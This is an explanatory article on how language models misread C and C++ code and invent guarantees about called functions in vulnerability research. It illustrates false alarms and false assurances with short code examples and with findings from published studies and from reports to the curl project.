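# Misleading code explanations and expert overreliance in AI-assisted vulnerability research

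## What a vulnerability claim asserts

Vulnerability research means finding software flaws that an attacker could use, proving that they are real, and helping the software's maintainers remove them. A researcher picks a target, reads or tests its code until something looks wrong, and then tries to trigger the suspected flaw. If that works, the researcher reports the flaw privately, and the maintainers judge the report, write a fix and release it. *SoK*, a review of the field by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), describes how automated tools turn up candidate flaws in bulk. So many of these candidates are false that sorting and proving them long remained a job for human experts.

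Many researchers now ask language models what a function does, what a library guarantees, or whether an attacker can reach a given piece of code. The answers are fluent and often right, but some are false, and the false ones read much like the rest. Overreliance means accepting a model's output more often than its accuracy warrants, and experienced people do it too.

### Chat, plugin, agent

The simplest way for a researcher to use a model is to paste a function or file into a chat window and ask what is wrong with it. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes the practice of 2025 as telling a chatbot to find bugs in a file and write the report. This sometimes worked very well, but mostly it produced what maintainers call slop, reports of flaws that nobody could reproduce. Used this way, the model does a kind of static analysis, which means inspecting code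 without running it, whereas dynamic analysis means watching the program while it runs.

Other researchers use the model inside a tool they already have. Reverse engineers work out what a program does when they have only the compiled file, and they rely on decompilers, which turn machine code back into something resembling C. Plugins now connect decompilers to language models. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria et al., 2026) surveyed 153 practitioners who had used models for this work. It found that 63.7% used them to summarise functions, 28.8% to recognise well-known functions and algorithms, 28.1% to rename variables and 23.3% to rename functions. Only 17.1% used them to look for vulnerabilities, and 2.1% to document library functions. So most of the reliance happens before anyone has mentioned a flaw, but a wrong summary or misleading function name can still become a premise in a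 claim the researcher makes later.

An agent is a system in which the model plans and carries out the whole task, searching a repository, opening files and often compiling and running code. Lbath and colleagues rate systems by how much of the work remains with the human. Their scale runs from a model that advises a person who performs every action to an agent that picks its own targets. By their account, models in 2024 mostly performed steps that people had specified, and by October 2025 agents could find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without help. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from one of the best models, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricts to selected partners. However, GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* partly credits strict, well-defined instructions for the company's earlier success at sorting alerts, and names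 hallucinations and extra false positives as the main worry when the model searches more freely.

These arrangements differ in how much code the model receives. A chat about one function usually leaves out the code that calls it and the code it calls, and the model fills the gap with plausible assumptions. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 judged a Linux kernel function safe, reasoning that callers always pass it a valid argument, which the model described as "an accepted kernel convention". Nothing in the code it had received supported this. Creed, the tool presented in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), also works on single functions, but it lists the conditions under which a flaw would appear and leaves them for someone to verify, because the calling code may already prevent the problem.

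### Four premises

Suppose a server receives network packets. The first two bytes of each packet give the length of a user name, and the name follows.

```c
struct session {
    char name[64];
    int  is_admin;
};

int set_name(struct session *s, const unsigned char *pkt, size_t pkt_len)
{
    size_t n;

    if (pkt_len < 2)
        return -1;
    n = get_length(pkt);            /* the length field */
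    memcpy(s->name, pkt + 2, n);    /* copy n bytes into name */
    return 0;
}
```

A vulnerability claim states that particular code has a flaw an attacker can use, and includes the premises behind that statement. For example, a researcher may say that a remote attacker can become an administrator by sending an over-long name. This claim has four premises.

1. Behaviour: `set_name` copies `n` bytes into a 64-byte array and never compares `n` with 64.
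2. Callees, the functions that this one calls: `get_length` returns the number in the packet as it stands, without rejecting or capping large values.
3. Reachability: an attacker can get a packet with a length field above 64 as far as the `memcpy` line.
4. Consequence: the surplus bytes land on `is_admin`, and the server later trusts that value.

The claim holds only if all four premises are true. If `get_length` returns at most 64, there is no overflow. If the loop that receives packets drops those with a large length field, the overflow is in the code but no attacker can trigger it. If the server looks up the user's rights afresh before each privileged action and never consults `is_admin`, an attacker can still corrupt memory but doesn't become an administrator this way. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, with independent doubts about each, should be only about 66% sure of the claim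 (0.9⁴). A fluent explanation presents all four premises in the same tone. Models misread C code, invent guarantees for callees and argue wrongly about reachability, and any one of these errors is enough to undermine the claim.

Reading or writing past the end of a buffer such as `name` is an out-of-bounds access. In C it is also undefined behaviour, which means that the language standard sets no result for it and the compiler may assume it never happens. Nobody can therefore settle the consequence premise from the rules of the language alone, because it depends on how the compiler arranged data in memory.

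Disproving the claim does not show that the function is safe, either. If `get_length` caps its result at 64, the claim about administrator access is false, but an attacker can still send a two-byte packet whose length field is 64. The `memcpy` line then reads 64 bytes from beyond the end of the packet and stores them as the user's name. A model that answers "safe, because the length is capped" is therefore wrong about the function, even though it describes `get_length` correctly.

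Reachability involves the program's state as well as the path to a line of code. The standard example is use-after-free, in which a program accesses memory through a pointer after releasing that memory. Hu and colleagues define it as a sequence in which an allocation puts memory into the allocated state, a release puts it into the freed state, and any later access is the flaw. According to *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), from the data-transfer program and library curl, an application could set a rarely used HTTP/2 option, reset its transfer object and then close it, and the closing step would touch a structure that the reset had already released. Judging that claim requires checking whether a real application makes those calls in that order. The curl project rated the flaw low in severity.

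Some tools build this structure into their checks. *Revelio* (2026), a system that hunts for memory errors, instructs its model to discard a hypothesis if it misreads the code, an earlier check always prevents the condition, no entry point leads to the path, the preconditions cannot all hold together, or the issue is code quality, not security. This is close to a list of ways the four premises can fail, although no item specifically covers callees. *VulnSAGE* (2026), which judges alerts from static-analysis tools, pairs each of the model's judgements with the facts about program structure that it assumes, and a separate checker decides whether those facts hold.

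*VulnSAGE* and *Revelio* differ on how to treat a premise that nobody can establish. *VulnSAGE* answers "uncertain" when support is missing, while in *Revelio* a hypothesis can stand as plausible if the model cannot definitively refute it. *Revelio*'s rule makes sense if somebody later tests the remaining hypotheses, but otherwise it will produce many false alarms.

Experts reject claims along the same lines. In May 2026 the curl team received a report from a Mythos scan of its source code, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026, daniel.haxx.se) that after some hours of digging the team was left with one. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's interface documentation already spells out, and the fourth was "just a bug". The three seem to have failed on the premise about the contract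 (what callers may rely on a function to do and what they must do in return), and the fourth on the premise about consequence. Similarly, Stenberg reports in the June 12, 2026 issue of his weekly letter, *Daniel's week*, that a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and produced twenty-two issues. One became a confirmed vulnerability, and the rest were unclear documentation, ordinary bugs and a few false positives.

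### Verdict and explanation

A model's answer consists of a verdict, vulnerable or safe, and an explanation of why. Either can be right while the other is wrong. Suppose the model calls the uncapped `set_name` vulnerable because `s` might be a null pointer. The verdict is right, but the explanation misses the overflow, so a maintainer who only adds the missing null check will leave the overflow in the code.

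*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from production software. A proposed change let users supply the identifier of a stored run, but the existing lookup code did not check that the run belonged to the user's project, so one customer could reach another's data. An automated reviewer correctly blocked the change, but the reason it gave was an unrelated problem with how the browser displayed secrets. Fixing that problem would have left the vulnerability in place. Chen and colleagues require a correct diagnosis to name the behaviour, the missing condition and the result, and to point to the code that establishes each premise.

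Running a program can confirm that it has a flaw, but that alone doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is correct. The confirmation may come from a proof of concept, which is an input or program that triggers the claimed flaw, or from a sanitizer, which is compiler instrumentation that reports memory and similar errors during a run.

### False alarms and false assurances

A false alarm is a claim that safe code is vulnerable. A false assurance is a claim that vulnerable code is safe, or that a protecting check exists when it does not. One harmful input is enough to prove a vulnerability claim, but a safety claim covers every input and every path, so even a hundred runs without a crash do little to establish it.

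False alarms tend to be discovered because somebody has to act on them, and that person eventually asks for an input that triggers the vulnerability. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, from the security audit firm SRLabs, recommends that nobody start work on a finding until it comes with a minimal reproducer, a failing test, or an argument that traces a path from untrusted input to the sensitive operation.

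Checking vulnerability reports takes maintainers' time. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg wrote that each report to curl occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or between one and a half and twelve hours in total. Some of the volunteers had perhaps three hours a week for the project, and only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be genuine. But by late May 2026, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), on the same site, reports were of far higher quality and arriving at double the 2025 rate, more than one a day. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of reports that maintainers confirm ranges from 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library.

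A false assurance gives nobody a reason to investigate further. A researcher who asks whether the length is checked and is wrongly told yes moves on to the next function. There is no report to reject and no reproducer that could fail, so the flaw remains for someone else to find, possibly an attacker. The field's statistics also leave out missed flaws. Lbath and colleagues score systems on the share of their findings that hold up, because people can check a finding, whereas the vulnerabilities that a system misses in real software are unknown. The 90.6% for Mythos Preview therefore doesn't measure misses.

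Later discoveries sometimes reveal a vulnerability that a review missed. The Mythos report on curl, which the team received on May 6, also contained the line "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found" and listed all authentication mechanisms among the areas covered. On May 14 a researcher reported a double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice, in curl's handling of SASL, a login framework that mail protocols use. curl's *CVE-2026-8925* (2026) gives the affected versions as 8.15.0 to 8.20.0, so the scanned code almost certainly contained the flaw. The use-after-free in the HTTP/2 option, reported on May 20, had been there since version 7.88.0. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) records another use-after-free, which dates back to version 7.44.0 and became known only in August.

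In fairness, the double free needs a build with one particular optional library, and the two use-after-free flaws involve little-used features. "Found zero" is also an accurate record of the search, but it gives false assurance to a reader who takes it as a statement about the code. Stenberg didn't read it that way, and wrote in the same post that there were more bugs to find. Other readers might well have made that mistake, because people tend to miss what a machine has not flagged, which psychologists count as part of automation bias.

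The difference is less clear-cut than this suggests. Some false alarms are never exposed, because changing the code is easier than disputing the report. SRLabs cites a change to OpenSC, a smart-card library, whose stated rationale was that scanners tend to flag a certain function. One observer read the change as a way to quiet the reports and doubted that the maintainers thought it made the code safer. False alarms also lead to missed vulnerabilities, because a team that sees enough of them learns to ignore the tool.

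Humans also give false assurances. Human auditors and fuzzers, which test a program with generated inputs, had already checked a great deal of old code before AI agents arrived. In the software where Lbath and colleagues could date the flaws, severe flaws at least ten years old surfaced in July to October 2026 at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of 2025.

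## Wrong claims about what C and C++ code does

In C, the premise about behaviour is harder to check than it looks, though it seems the easiest of the four premises in a vulnerability claim because the code is on the screen. C converts numbers between types without any visible sign, evaluates conditions in an order that a reader can overlook, and leaves many operations undefined, and C++ inherits nearly all of these rules. A false explanation of such code often sounds right because it describes what the programmer intended, but a few concrete values are usually enough to refute it.

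### Order of evaluation

This loop searches a string for a character, beginning at position `start`.

```c
unsigned len = strlen(str);
for (unsigned i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++)
    if (str[i] == goal)
        return i;
```

In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked an agent built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash models whether the read of `str[i]` is safe. They told it to assume that `str` is not null and ends with a terminator, the zero byte that marks the end of a C string. In several runs the agent answered that the read is safe because `i < len` keeps `i` inside the string and the loop stops at the terminator anyway.

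Both reasons fail for some values of `start`. C evaluates the left side of `&&` first, so the program reads `str[i]` before it compares `i` with `len`. If the string "abc" is stored in a four-byte array and `start` is 10, the program reads `str[10]`, which is past the end of the array, before it compares 10 with the length, 3. The terminator can't stop the loop because the search starts beyond it.

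Sistla and colleagues write that the read is out of bounds if `start >= len`, which is slightly loose. When `start` is 3, equal to `len`, the program validly reads the terminator and the loop ends. The first out-of-bounds read occurs when `start` is 4, so someone who tested only 3 would see nothing wrong.

In other runs with the same question and code, the agent correctly answered that the read is safe only if `start` is a valid position, so a false assurance may not recur when the question is repeated.

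Small models make this mistake more persistently. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop over an array `A` of `N` = 1,024 integers.

```c
for (i = 0; A[i] != 0; i++)
    if (i >= N)
        break;
```

If no element is zero, `i` reaches 1,024, and the loop condition reads `A[1024]` before the body can compare `i` with `N`. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, classified the program as safe in all eight attempts. In the excerpt that Bayer and colleagues print, its explanation was that the accesses were valid because the array was on the stack. They then trained the model on 3,208 records of an analysis tool tracing how a program reaches an error, and the retrained model found the flaw in all four attempts.

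The opposite error is to overlook a check that does come first. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI-generated report to curl about a call to `strcpy`, which copies a string without checking whether it fits. The destination held 40 bytes, but two lines earlier the code returned an error if the string's length was 40 or more. A curl developer asked the reporter why that check was not enough. Liu and colleagues could make the copy overflow only by inventing a version of the preceding function that reported the wrong length.

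### Signed lengths

An `int` in C can be negative, and a check that only sets an upper limit lets negative values through.

```c
char get(char *x, int len, int index)
{
    if (index < len)
        return x[index];
    return 0;
}
```

Sistla and colleagues told the agent that `len` is the size of the buffer and asked whether `x[index]` is safe. In one run, it answered that the function checks whether `index` is within the buffer and returns 0 if it is not. But if `len` is 16 and `index` is −1, the comparison −1 < 16 is true, and the function reads the byte before the buffer. Another run correctly warned about a null `x` and a negative `index`.

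That second answer, which Sistla and colleagues label correct, reaches the right verdict, but one of its three reasons is wrong. The faulty reason is that if `len` is negative and `index` is not, then `index < len` is true and the function reads out of bounds. With an `index` of 0 and a `len` of −1, the comparison is 0 < −1, which is false, so the function returns 0 without reading the buffer.

Negative lengths do more damage when the program passes them to a function that expects an unsigned number.

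```c
char buf[64];
int n = read_length(pkt);
if (n > 64)
    return -1;
memcpy(buf, pkt + 4, n);
```

A model might generate the explanation that the function rejects any length above 64 and so copies at most 64 bytes. But if `n` is −1, it passes the check. `memcpy` takes its length as an unsigned `size_t`, so on a 64-bit machine −1 becomes 18,446,744,073,709,551,615.

Now suppose the programmer had written `if (n > sizeof(buf))`, which looks like the same check. `sizeof` yields a `size_t`, so C converts `n` to that type before comparing. This turns −1 into the huge number one line earlier, in the comparison itself, and the function rejects it. A person or model that has learned to flag signed lengths by sight will raise a false alarm here.

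### Wrapping sums

An unsigned 32-bit integer holds values up to 4,294,967,295, and larger results wrap around, starting again from zero. This matters when code checks a sum and then uses the numbers that were added.

```c
uint32_t total = a + b;
if (total > sizeof(buf))
    return -1;
memcpy(buf, p, a);
memcpy(buf + a, q, b);
```

The two pieces together can exceed the 64 bytes of `buf`, though the natural explanation of the code is that they can't. If `a` is 4,294,967,280 and `b` is 32, their true sum is 4,294,967,312, which wraps to 16. The check passes, and the first `memcpy` tries to copy about four gigabytes.

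A model can identify wrapping and still reach the wrong conclusion. Bayer and colleagues gave 14 models a program that subtracts 2 from an unsigned number until it reaches zero, and asked whether the program always ends. Mistral Large 3 correctly identified that odd numbers wrap, but wrongly answered that repeated subtraction would still reach zero. Starting from 1, the values run 4,294,967,295, then 4,294,967,293, and continue through the odd numbers without ever reaching zero. The model also miscalculated the first step as 4,294,967,294, an even number.

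Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Detection*, gave a short C program to GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1. All three wrongly reported an integer overflow in a sum that comes close to the limit but stays below it. ESBMC, a model checker (a tool that mathematically explores a program's possible executions), proved in 0.73 seconds on a laptop that no overflow occurs.

Whether a loop of this kind overflows depends on its exact bounds. A loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 92,681 produces 4,294,930,221, which fits in an unsigned 32-bit integer with 37,074 to spare. If the loop also adds 92,682, the sum wraps. Someone who looks only for a growing sum without a check will flag both loops, although only the second one wraps.

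Results from one program and three models are only anecdotal evidence, and Tihanyi and colleagues present a second program that gives the opposite result. It has a loop of a billion iterations and no vulnerability. They found that a model easily identifies it as free of vulnerabilities, whereas ESBMC took 46 seconds for the first million iterations and would have needed about 12.7 hours for all of them. The models they used are also old now.

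Another report to curl described a flaw that would occur only under far-fetched conditions. Curl adds a cookie's lifetime to the current time and caps the result at the largest signed 64-bit value, about 9.2 quintillion. The report alleged that the cap fails if the current time is large enough. The curl developers replied that the time would have to exceed that largest value, while the clock in 2026 stands at about 1.8 billion seconds. Liu and colleagues point out that the C standard does not fix the size of the time type, so a hypothetical machine with a 65-bit clock would have the flaw.

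### Integer promotion

C converts values of types smaller than `int` to `int` before doing arithmetic on them, a step called integer promotion. For example, if `hdr` and `body` are lengths that arrive as single bytes, C converts both to `int` before any arithmetic.

```c
uint8_t hdr, body;              /* filled from the packet */
uint8_t total = hdr + body;
if (hdr + body < hdr)           /* meant to catch wrapping */
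    return -1;
char *out = malloc(total);
memcpy(out, src, hdr + body);
```

The check `hdr + body < hdr` is never true for any pair of bytes, because the program computes the sum as an `int`. A model might wrongly describe the sum as wrapping at 256 and conclude that the function rejects overflows. If `hdr` is 200 and `body` is 100, the sum is 300, which is not less than 200. Assigning the sum to `total` then reduces it to 44, so the program reserves 44 bytes and copies 300. Comparing `total` with `hdr` would have caught the overflow, because 44 is less than 200.

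Promotion can also cause undefined behaviour in unsigned arithmetic that looks safe. On a machine with a 32-bit `int`, C promotes two `uint16_t` operands to signed `int` before multiplying them. If both are 65,535, the product is 4,294,836,225, which exceeds the `int` maximum of 2,147,483,647 and causes a signed overflow, which is undefined. It is therefore wrong to explain that the result wraps because both operands are unsigned.

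### Aliasing and lifetime

Two expressions alias each other if they refer to the same memory. Whether they do can depend on a declaration elsewhere, as in this function, adapted from an example by Liu and colleagues.

```c
int first(struct rec *r)
{
    int *p = r->vals;
    memset(r, 0, sizeof(*r));   /* fill the structure with zeros */
    return p[0];
}
```

If `struct rec` contains the array `int vals[3]`, then `p` points into the structure, `memset` erases the values, and the function always returns 0. If it contains the pointer `int *vals`, then `memset` erases only the pointer and leaves the numbers in memory, so the function returns 7 if the first number is 7. The function alone doesn't show which declaration applies, so a definite answer from a model that sees only the function is a guess, and the reader may not realize it. A researcher checking whether a program wipes a password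 from memory would need opposite answers in the two cases.

Aliases also explain many use-after-free flaws.

```c
struct buf *old = s->cur;
free(s->cur);
s->cur = NULL;
log_length(old->len);
```

The last line reads freed memory because `old` still holds the block's address. A plausible false explanation is that nothing can reach that memory because the code sets the pointer to null right after the release. The code sets `s->cur` to null but never clears `old`. The program may appear to work until something else reuses the block.

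Models have been able to find memory errors in short programs for some time. In *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?*, Mhatre, Nader and colleagues (2025) gave short C++ programs to ChatGPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and LLaMA 4, and all three correctly identified a double free, a use-after-free and a null pointer access. The models did worse on subtler security flaws and on large production code. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, found that models did worst on alarms about null pointers and best on those about division by zero. The hard cases involved long code, pointer manipulation and deeply nested data structures. Models seem to have less trouble with the rule that freed memory must not be used than with tracking which pointer holds which address across many lines.

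### Checks that the compiler may remove

Because the compiler may disregard undefined behaviour, a check can be present in the source and missing from the compiled program.

```c
int n = s->len;
if (s == NULL)
    return -1;
```

The first line of this code dereferences `s` before the code tests whether `s` is null, so it is wrong to say that the code handles a null pointer by returning −1. Dereferencing a null pointer is undefined behavior, so the compiler may assume that `s` isn't null and delete the test. On most desktop systems, the dereference would crash the program before it reached the test anyway. Where address zero is readable, as on some embedded devices, the function continues with a null pointer if the test has been deleted.

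Checks for signed overflow fail in a similar way.

```c
int len = read_length(pkt);
if (len + 16 < len)             /* meant to catch overflow */
    return -1;
```

If `len` is 2,147,483,647, the largest `int`, a model that treats signed overflow as wrapping will calculate that `len + 16` is −2,147,483,633 and conclude that the check `len + 16 < len` catches the overflow. But signed overflow is undefined, so the compiler may assume that adding 16 always gives a larger number and remove the check, as GCC and Clang commonly do when they optimise. The check would work if `len` were an `unsigned int`, because unsigned arithmetic is defined to wrap. It would also work if the project were compiled with GCC's `-fwrapv` option, which makes signed arithmetic wrap, so the source code alone doesn't show whether the check works.

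Some models' explanations rely on what usually happens when a program runs instead of the rule the models were asked to apply. Bayer and colleagues describe a program that fills a 40-byte structure with `memset` but passes a length of 41. Devstral 2, a coding model from Mistral, identified both numbers correctly but classified the program as acceptable on the grounds that the extra byte was still on the stack and would not cause a crash. Writing past the end of an object is a memory-safety violation even if the program doesn't crash, as it probably wouldn't on many machines.

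Not every undefined operation is a vulnerability. In *Undefined Behavior in C and C++*, Ruohonen and Sierszecki (2026) carried out 59 simple tasks on a Linux desktop with a sanitizer checking for undefined behaviour. They collected nearly 11,000 distinct warnings from 32 programs and libraries, and logging in alone produced over 500. Most concerned the hidden pointers that C++ programs use to look up an object's virtual functions. A model that reports undefined behaviour in ordinary software may well be right under the language's rules, but the researcher still has to establish what the consequence is.

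### How often models misread C

Examples show that models make these errors but not how often. The best measurement for C is from Bayer and colleagues, who tested 14 models on 500 tasks from a competition for verification tools. The models had to say whether each program had a particular flaw, and half of the programs did. The tasks covered memory safety, overflow, termination, data races (threads touching the same memory without coordination) and whether a program can reach an error function.

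Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, was right about 98.3% of the sound programs and 92.0% of the flawed ones. Four of the models missed more than half of the flaws. Memory safety was the hardest category, and no model caught more than 88.5% of those violations. Program length also mattered, and Opus 4.7 found only 77.7% of the flaws in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Every program was a single file of under 400 lines, so the models were given all of the code.

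The models mistook flawed programs for safe ones far more often than the reverse. In one run through the benchmark, Bayer and colleagues counted 1,069 errors of the first kind and 148 of the second. Claude Opus 4.7 then sorted the errors by cause. Of the 273 missed memory-safety violations, it attributed 186 to a case the model had not considered, 77 to a flaw the model had noticed and then dismissed, and only 8 to incorrect reasoning. For overflows, it attributed 57 of 214 to incorrect reasoning. These classifications deserve some caution, especially since Claude Opus 4.7 was also one of the models tested, but the gap between 186 and 8 would remain even if many of them were wrong.

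Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, reached a similar view from two preliminary experiments with a DeepSeek chat model. Their main experiment concerns how models treat an analysis tool's notes, but they first tested whether models misread code at all. They asked the model to predict the output of 135 Python programs step by step, then split its reasoning into 1,257 claims and checked each one. None of the 337 claims about program structure was wrong. The only errors concerned values in a particular run, such as a miscounted length or number of loop iterations. Of the claims about such values, 3.0% were wrong in one set of programs and 0.4% in the other.

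This is impressive, but most of the rules in the examples above do not apply to Python, which has no raw pointers and whose ordinary integers neither wrap nor overflow. Even for Python, zero errors in 337 claims are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.9%, or higher if claims in the same chain of reasoning tend to be wrong together.

In the second experiment, Liu and Gao gave a model 30 pairs of real C and C++ functions, each consisting of a vulnerable version and its fix. The model judged both versions correctly in only 10 pairs. From reading its answers, Liu and Gao concluded that its statements about the code were almost always correct, and that its errors came from leaving something out or misjudging what the facts meant. "Almost always" is their impression, not a count, and it comes from one model and 60 functions. Supplying facts from a program analyser raised the score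 only to 11 pairs. Arranging those facts as a checklist lowered it to 5 or 6, because the model called more functions safe after working through the list.

Misreadings and omissions are also harder to separate than these results suggest. Sistla and colleagues classed the `index < len` answer as a failure to consider every aspect of the problem, but the answer treats "`index` is less than `len`" as equivalent to "`index` is within the buffer", which is false in C. A reviewer will mark the explanation correct if they check only that the function makes the comparison, and not what the comparison guarantees.

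Other studies suggest that many false alarms come from code the model never received. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) sorted 5,896 false alarms by cause. Some came from misinterpreted code, but a major cause, for both model-based and traditional tools, was that the analysis did not extend to the calling or called functions. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 try to build running programs that would confirm 12 false reports to curl. Given only the function in question, it succeeded for four, each time by inventing context that contradicted the curl developers' account of the code. After Liu and colleagues added the missing facts to the prompt, it succeeded for none.

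Weaker or specialised models still misread the code itself. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on vulnerability data. Most of their false alarms appeared to come from misread control flow or invented facts about library functions, though a model did this classification. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested open models on a small C-like language and supplied its formal rules in the prompt. Accuracy still fell significantly on programs generated by another model or a fuzzer, which are more complex than human-written programs.

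Flat misstatements about a visible line of C are probably uncommon in current models and becoming rarer. Bayer and colleagues did not let most models in their comparison reason step by step first. When they let Qwen3-32B do so, its detection of flaws rose from 56.9% to 77.8%, though the smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve. Researchers who use the best models with reasoning switched on can expect fewer errors like the one about `&&`, and have more reason to worry about inputs that the explanation leaves out. Someone could confirm that every sentence in an explanation of `get` is accurate and still miss the flaw because none of them mentions a negative index.

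## Invented guarantees about libraries and called functions

A researcher who has worked out every input that matters to a function still depends on the functions it calls, which are usually less familiar. The source code for those functions is in another file or project, so asking a model what they guarantee saves time.

A function's contract binds both the function and its callers. For example, `strlen` returns the number of characters before a string's terminator, and the caller must pass a pointer to a string that has one. C compilers enforce almost none of this. The declaration of `strlen` gives only the types of its argument and result. The rest of the contract is in a manual page, a comment, the callee's code or the memory of the people who maintain it. A model that receives only the calling function has to fill in the contract from its training.

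Models sometimes describe a function, option or parameter that doesn't exist, or one that exists but lacks the guarantee the model claims. A model may also cite a manual page, a "convention" or a CVE entry (a record in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) that doesn't support its claim. Searching the source exposes an invented name in seconds, but an invented guarantee is harder to catch because the name, the arguments and the file are all correct.

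### Contracts that decide security questions

Take the question of who frees memory.

```c
if (queue_msg(q, msg) < 0)
    free(msg);
```

This code is correct if `queue_msg` leaves the message with the caller when it fails. If `queue_msg` releases the message itself before returning the error, the code frees it twice. If it fails after linking the message into the queue, the queue keeps a pointer to freed memory. A model that sees only these two lines and approves them is relying on the usual convention that a failed call leaves ownership with the caller. The Linux function `device_register` breaks that convention. According to the comment above the function, if it fails, the caller must give up its reference to the device with `put_device` and never free the device directly.

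Ownership errors can also occur between two functions of the same library. curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) describes one between curl's reset and closing calls.

Most C functions that produce a string terminate it, but Liu and colleagues name `strncpy`, `strxfrm` and `readlink` as exceptions. If `strncpy` copies a 40-character string into a 40-byte buffer, it writes no terminator, so a later `strlen` reads past the end. The AI-generated report to curl about a `strcpy` call recommended `strncpy` as the safer choice. A length check already made the `strcpy` call safe. Without that check, `strncpy` would have prevented an out-of-bounds write but could have led to an out-of-bounds read.

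Return values cause similar trouble. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) describes a flaw in libgit2, a C implementation of Git. The function `git_pkt_parse_line` could return 0, its code for success, and also set the caller's pointer to null. The caller then used the pointer without checking it, although a return of 0 did not guarantee that the pointer was valid.

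A function's contract also covers whether it accepts or returns null. C guarantees that `free(NULL)` does nothing, but a project's own `session_free` may crash on the same argument. In the Linux kernel, `devm_kasprintf` formats text into newly allocated memory and returns null if the allocation fails. A driver used the result without checking for null, and the bug became CVE-2025-21982. According to *VULPO* (2025), models such as Qwen3-4B consistently label this code safe when given only the driver function.

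Locks are harder still, because the rule often appears in neither function.

```c
struct session *s = find_session(table, id);
s->last_seen = now;
```

A model's explanation might be that this access is safe because `find_session` takes the table's lock. If `find_session` releases the lock before it returns, another thread can free the session between the lookup and the access. The code is then safe only if the caller holds the lock across both, or if something else keeps the session alive.

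### What `snprintf` returns

The C function `snprintf` writes formatted text into a buffer and takes the buffer's size as a limit. Programmers use it because it does not write past that limit, and they often build a longer string with several calls.

```c
char buf[16];
size_t off = 0;
off += snprintf(buf + off, sizeof(buf) - off, "%s", user);
off += snprintf(buf + off, sizeof(buf) - off, "@%s", host);
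```

This code can overflow `buf`, though it is easy to mistake for safe because each call seems to receive only the space that remains. Suppose `user` has 20 characters. The first call stores 15 of them and a terminator, which fills the buffer exactly. It returns 20, because `snprintf` returns the length it would have written if there had been room. The offset becomes 20, so the next line calculates the remaining space as 16 − 20. Both numbers are unsigned, so on a 64-bit machine the result wraps to 18,446,744,073,709,551,612. The second call therefore has practically no limit. If `host` is "example.org", it writes 13 bytes, starting four bytes past the end of `buf`.

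`snprintf` never writes more than the size it receives, but the caller passed the wrong size. A model can describe this limit accurately, cite the manual for it and still be wrong about the code if it overlooks the return value, which the same manual page explains.

Testing can easily miss the boundary. A 16-character name is already one character too long, but it makes the offset 16 and the remaining space 0, so the second call writes nothing. The overflow starts at 17 characters. To prevent it, the program has to compare each return value with the remaining space before adding it to the offset.

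The same four lines behave differently inside the Linux kernel, whose own `snprintf` rejects any size above the largest `int`, logs a warning and returns 0. The kernel also has `scnprintf`, which returns the number of characters it actually stored. With `scnprintf`, the first call returns 15, so the second has one byte left and writes only a terminator. A model that confuses the two functions will raise a false alarm about code that uses `scnprintf`, or give a false assurance about ordinary programs that use `snprintf`.

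### Guarantees inferred from names

Sistla and colleagues gave their agent two versions of a piece of C++ code and asked whether they were equivalent. One version ran a block if `session_input.has_value()` was true, and the other ran it if `IsEmpty(session_input)` was false. The agent said the versions were equivalent, reasoning from "common C++ programming patterns and standard library conventions" that the two functions are opposites.

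Sistla and colleagues then supplied both definitions in the prompt. `has_value` returns a stored flag, `has_data`. `IsEmpty` checks whether `ByteSizeLong()` is zero, which in Google's Protocol Buffers means that the message would take up no bytes when written out. A message can be present and still take up no bytes, for instance if every field has its default value. `has_value` is then true, so the first version runs the block. `IsEmpty` is also true, so the second version skips it, and the program's status record keeps whatever it held before. The agent still answered that both conditions mean the session has data.

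This is a single example, and the Gemini models behind the agent are old. It is still instructive because the agent had been told that it had not seen the code and must confirm every assumption by looking at the source. Neither that instruction nor the source itself corrected the assumptions it drew from the names.

Names are usually good evidence, so this error is easy to make. In the `strcpy` report, the code is safe only if the variable `randlen` holds the length of the string `randstr`. Liu and colleagues point out that the shared prefix and the ending "len" suggest this to both people and models, and in curl it is true. This function, adapted from another of their examples, shows how a name could mislead.

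```c
void copy_bytes(char *to, const char *from, size_t count)
{
    while (count-- > 0)
        *to++ = *from++;
}
```

A model may assume that `copy_bytes` has the same contract as `memcpy`, whose two buffers must not overlap, and call the function correct. But if the developer meant `copy_bytes` to handle overlapping buffers, the function has a bug. Shifting "abcd" one place to the right within the same array should leave "aabcd", but this loop leaves "aaaaa". The function doesn't show which contract the developer intended.

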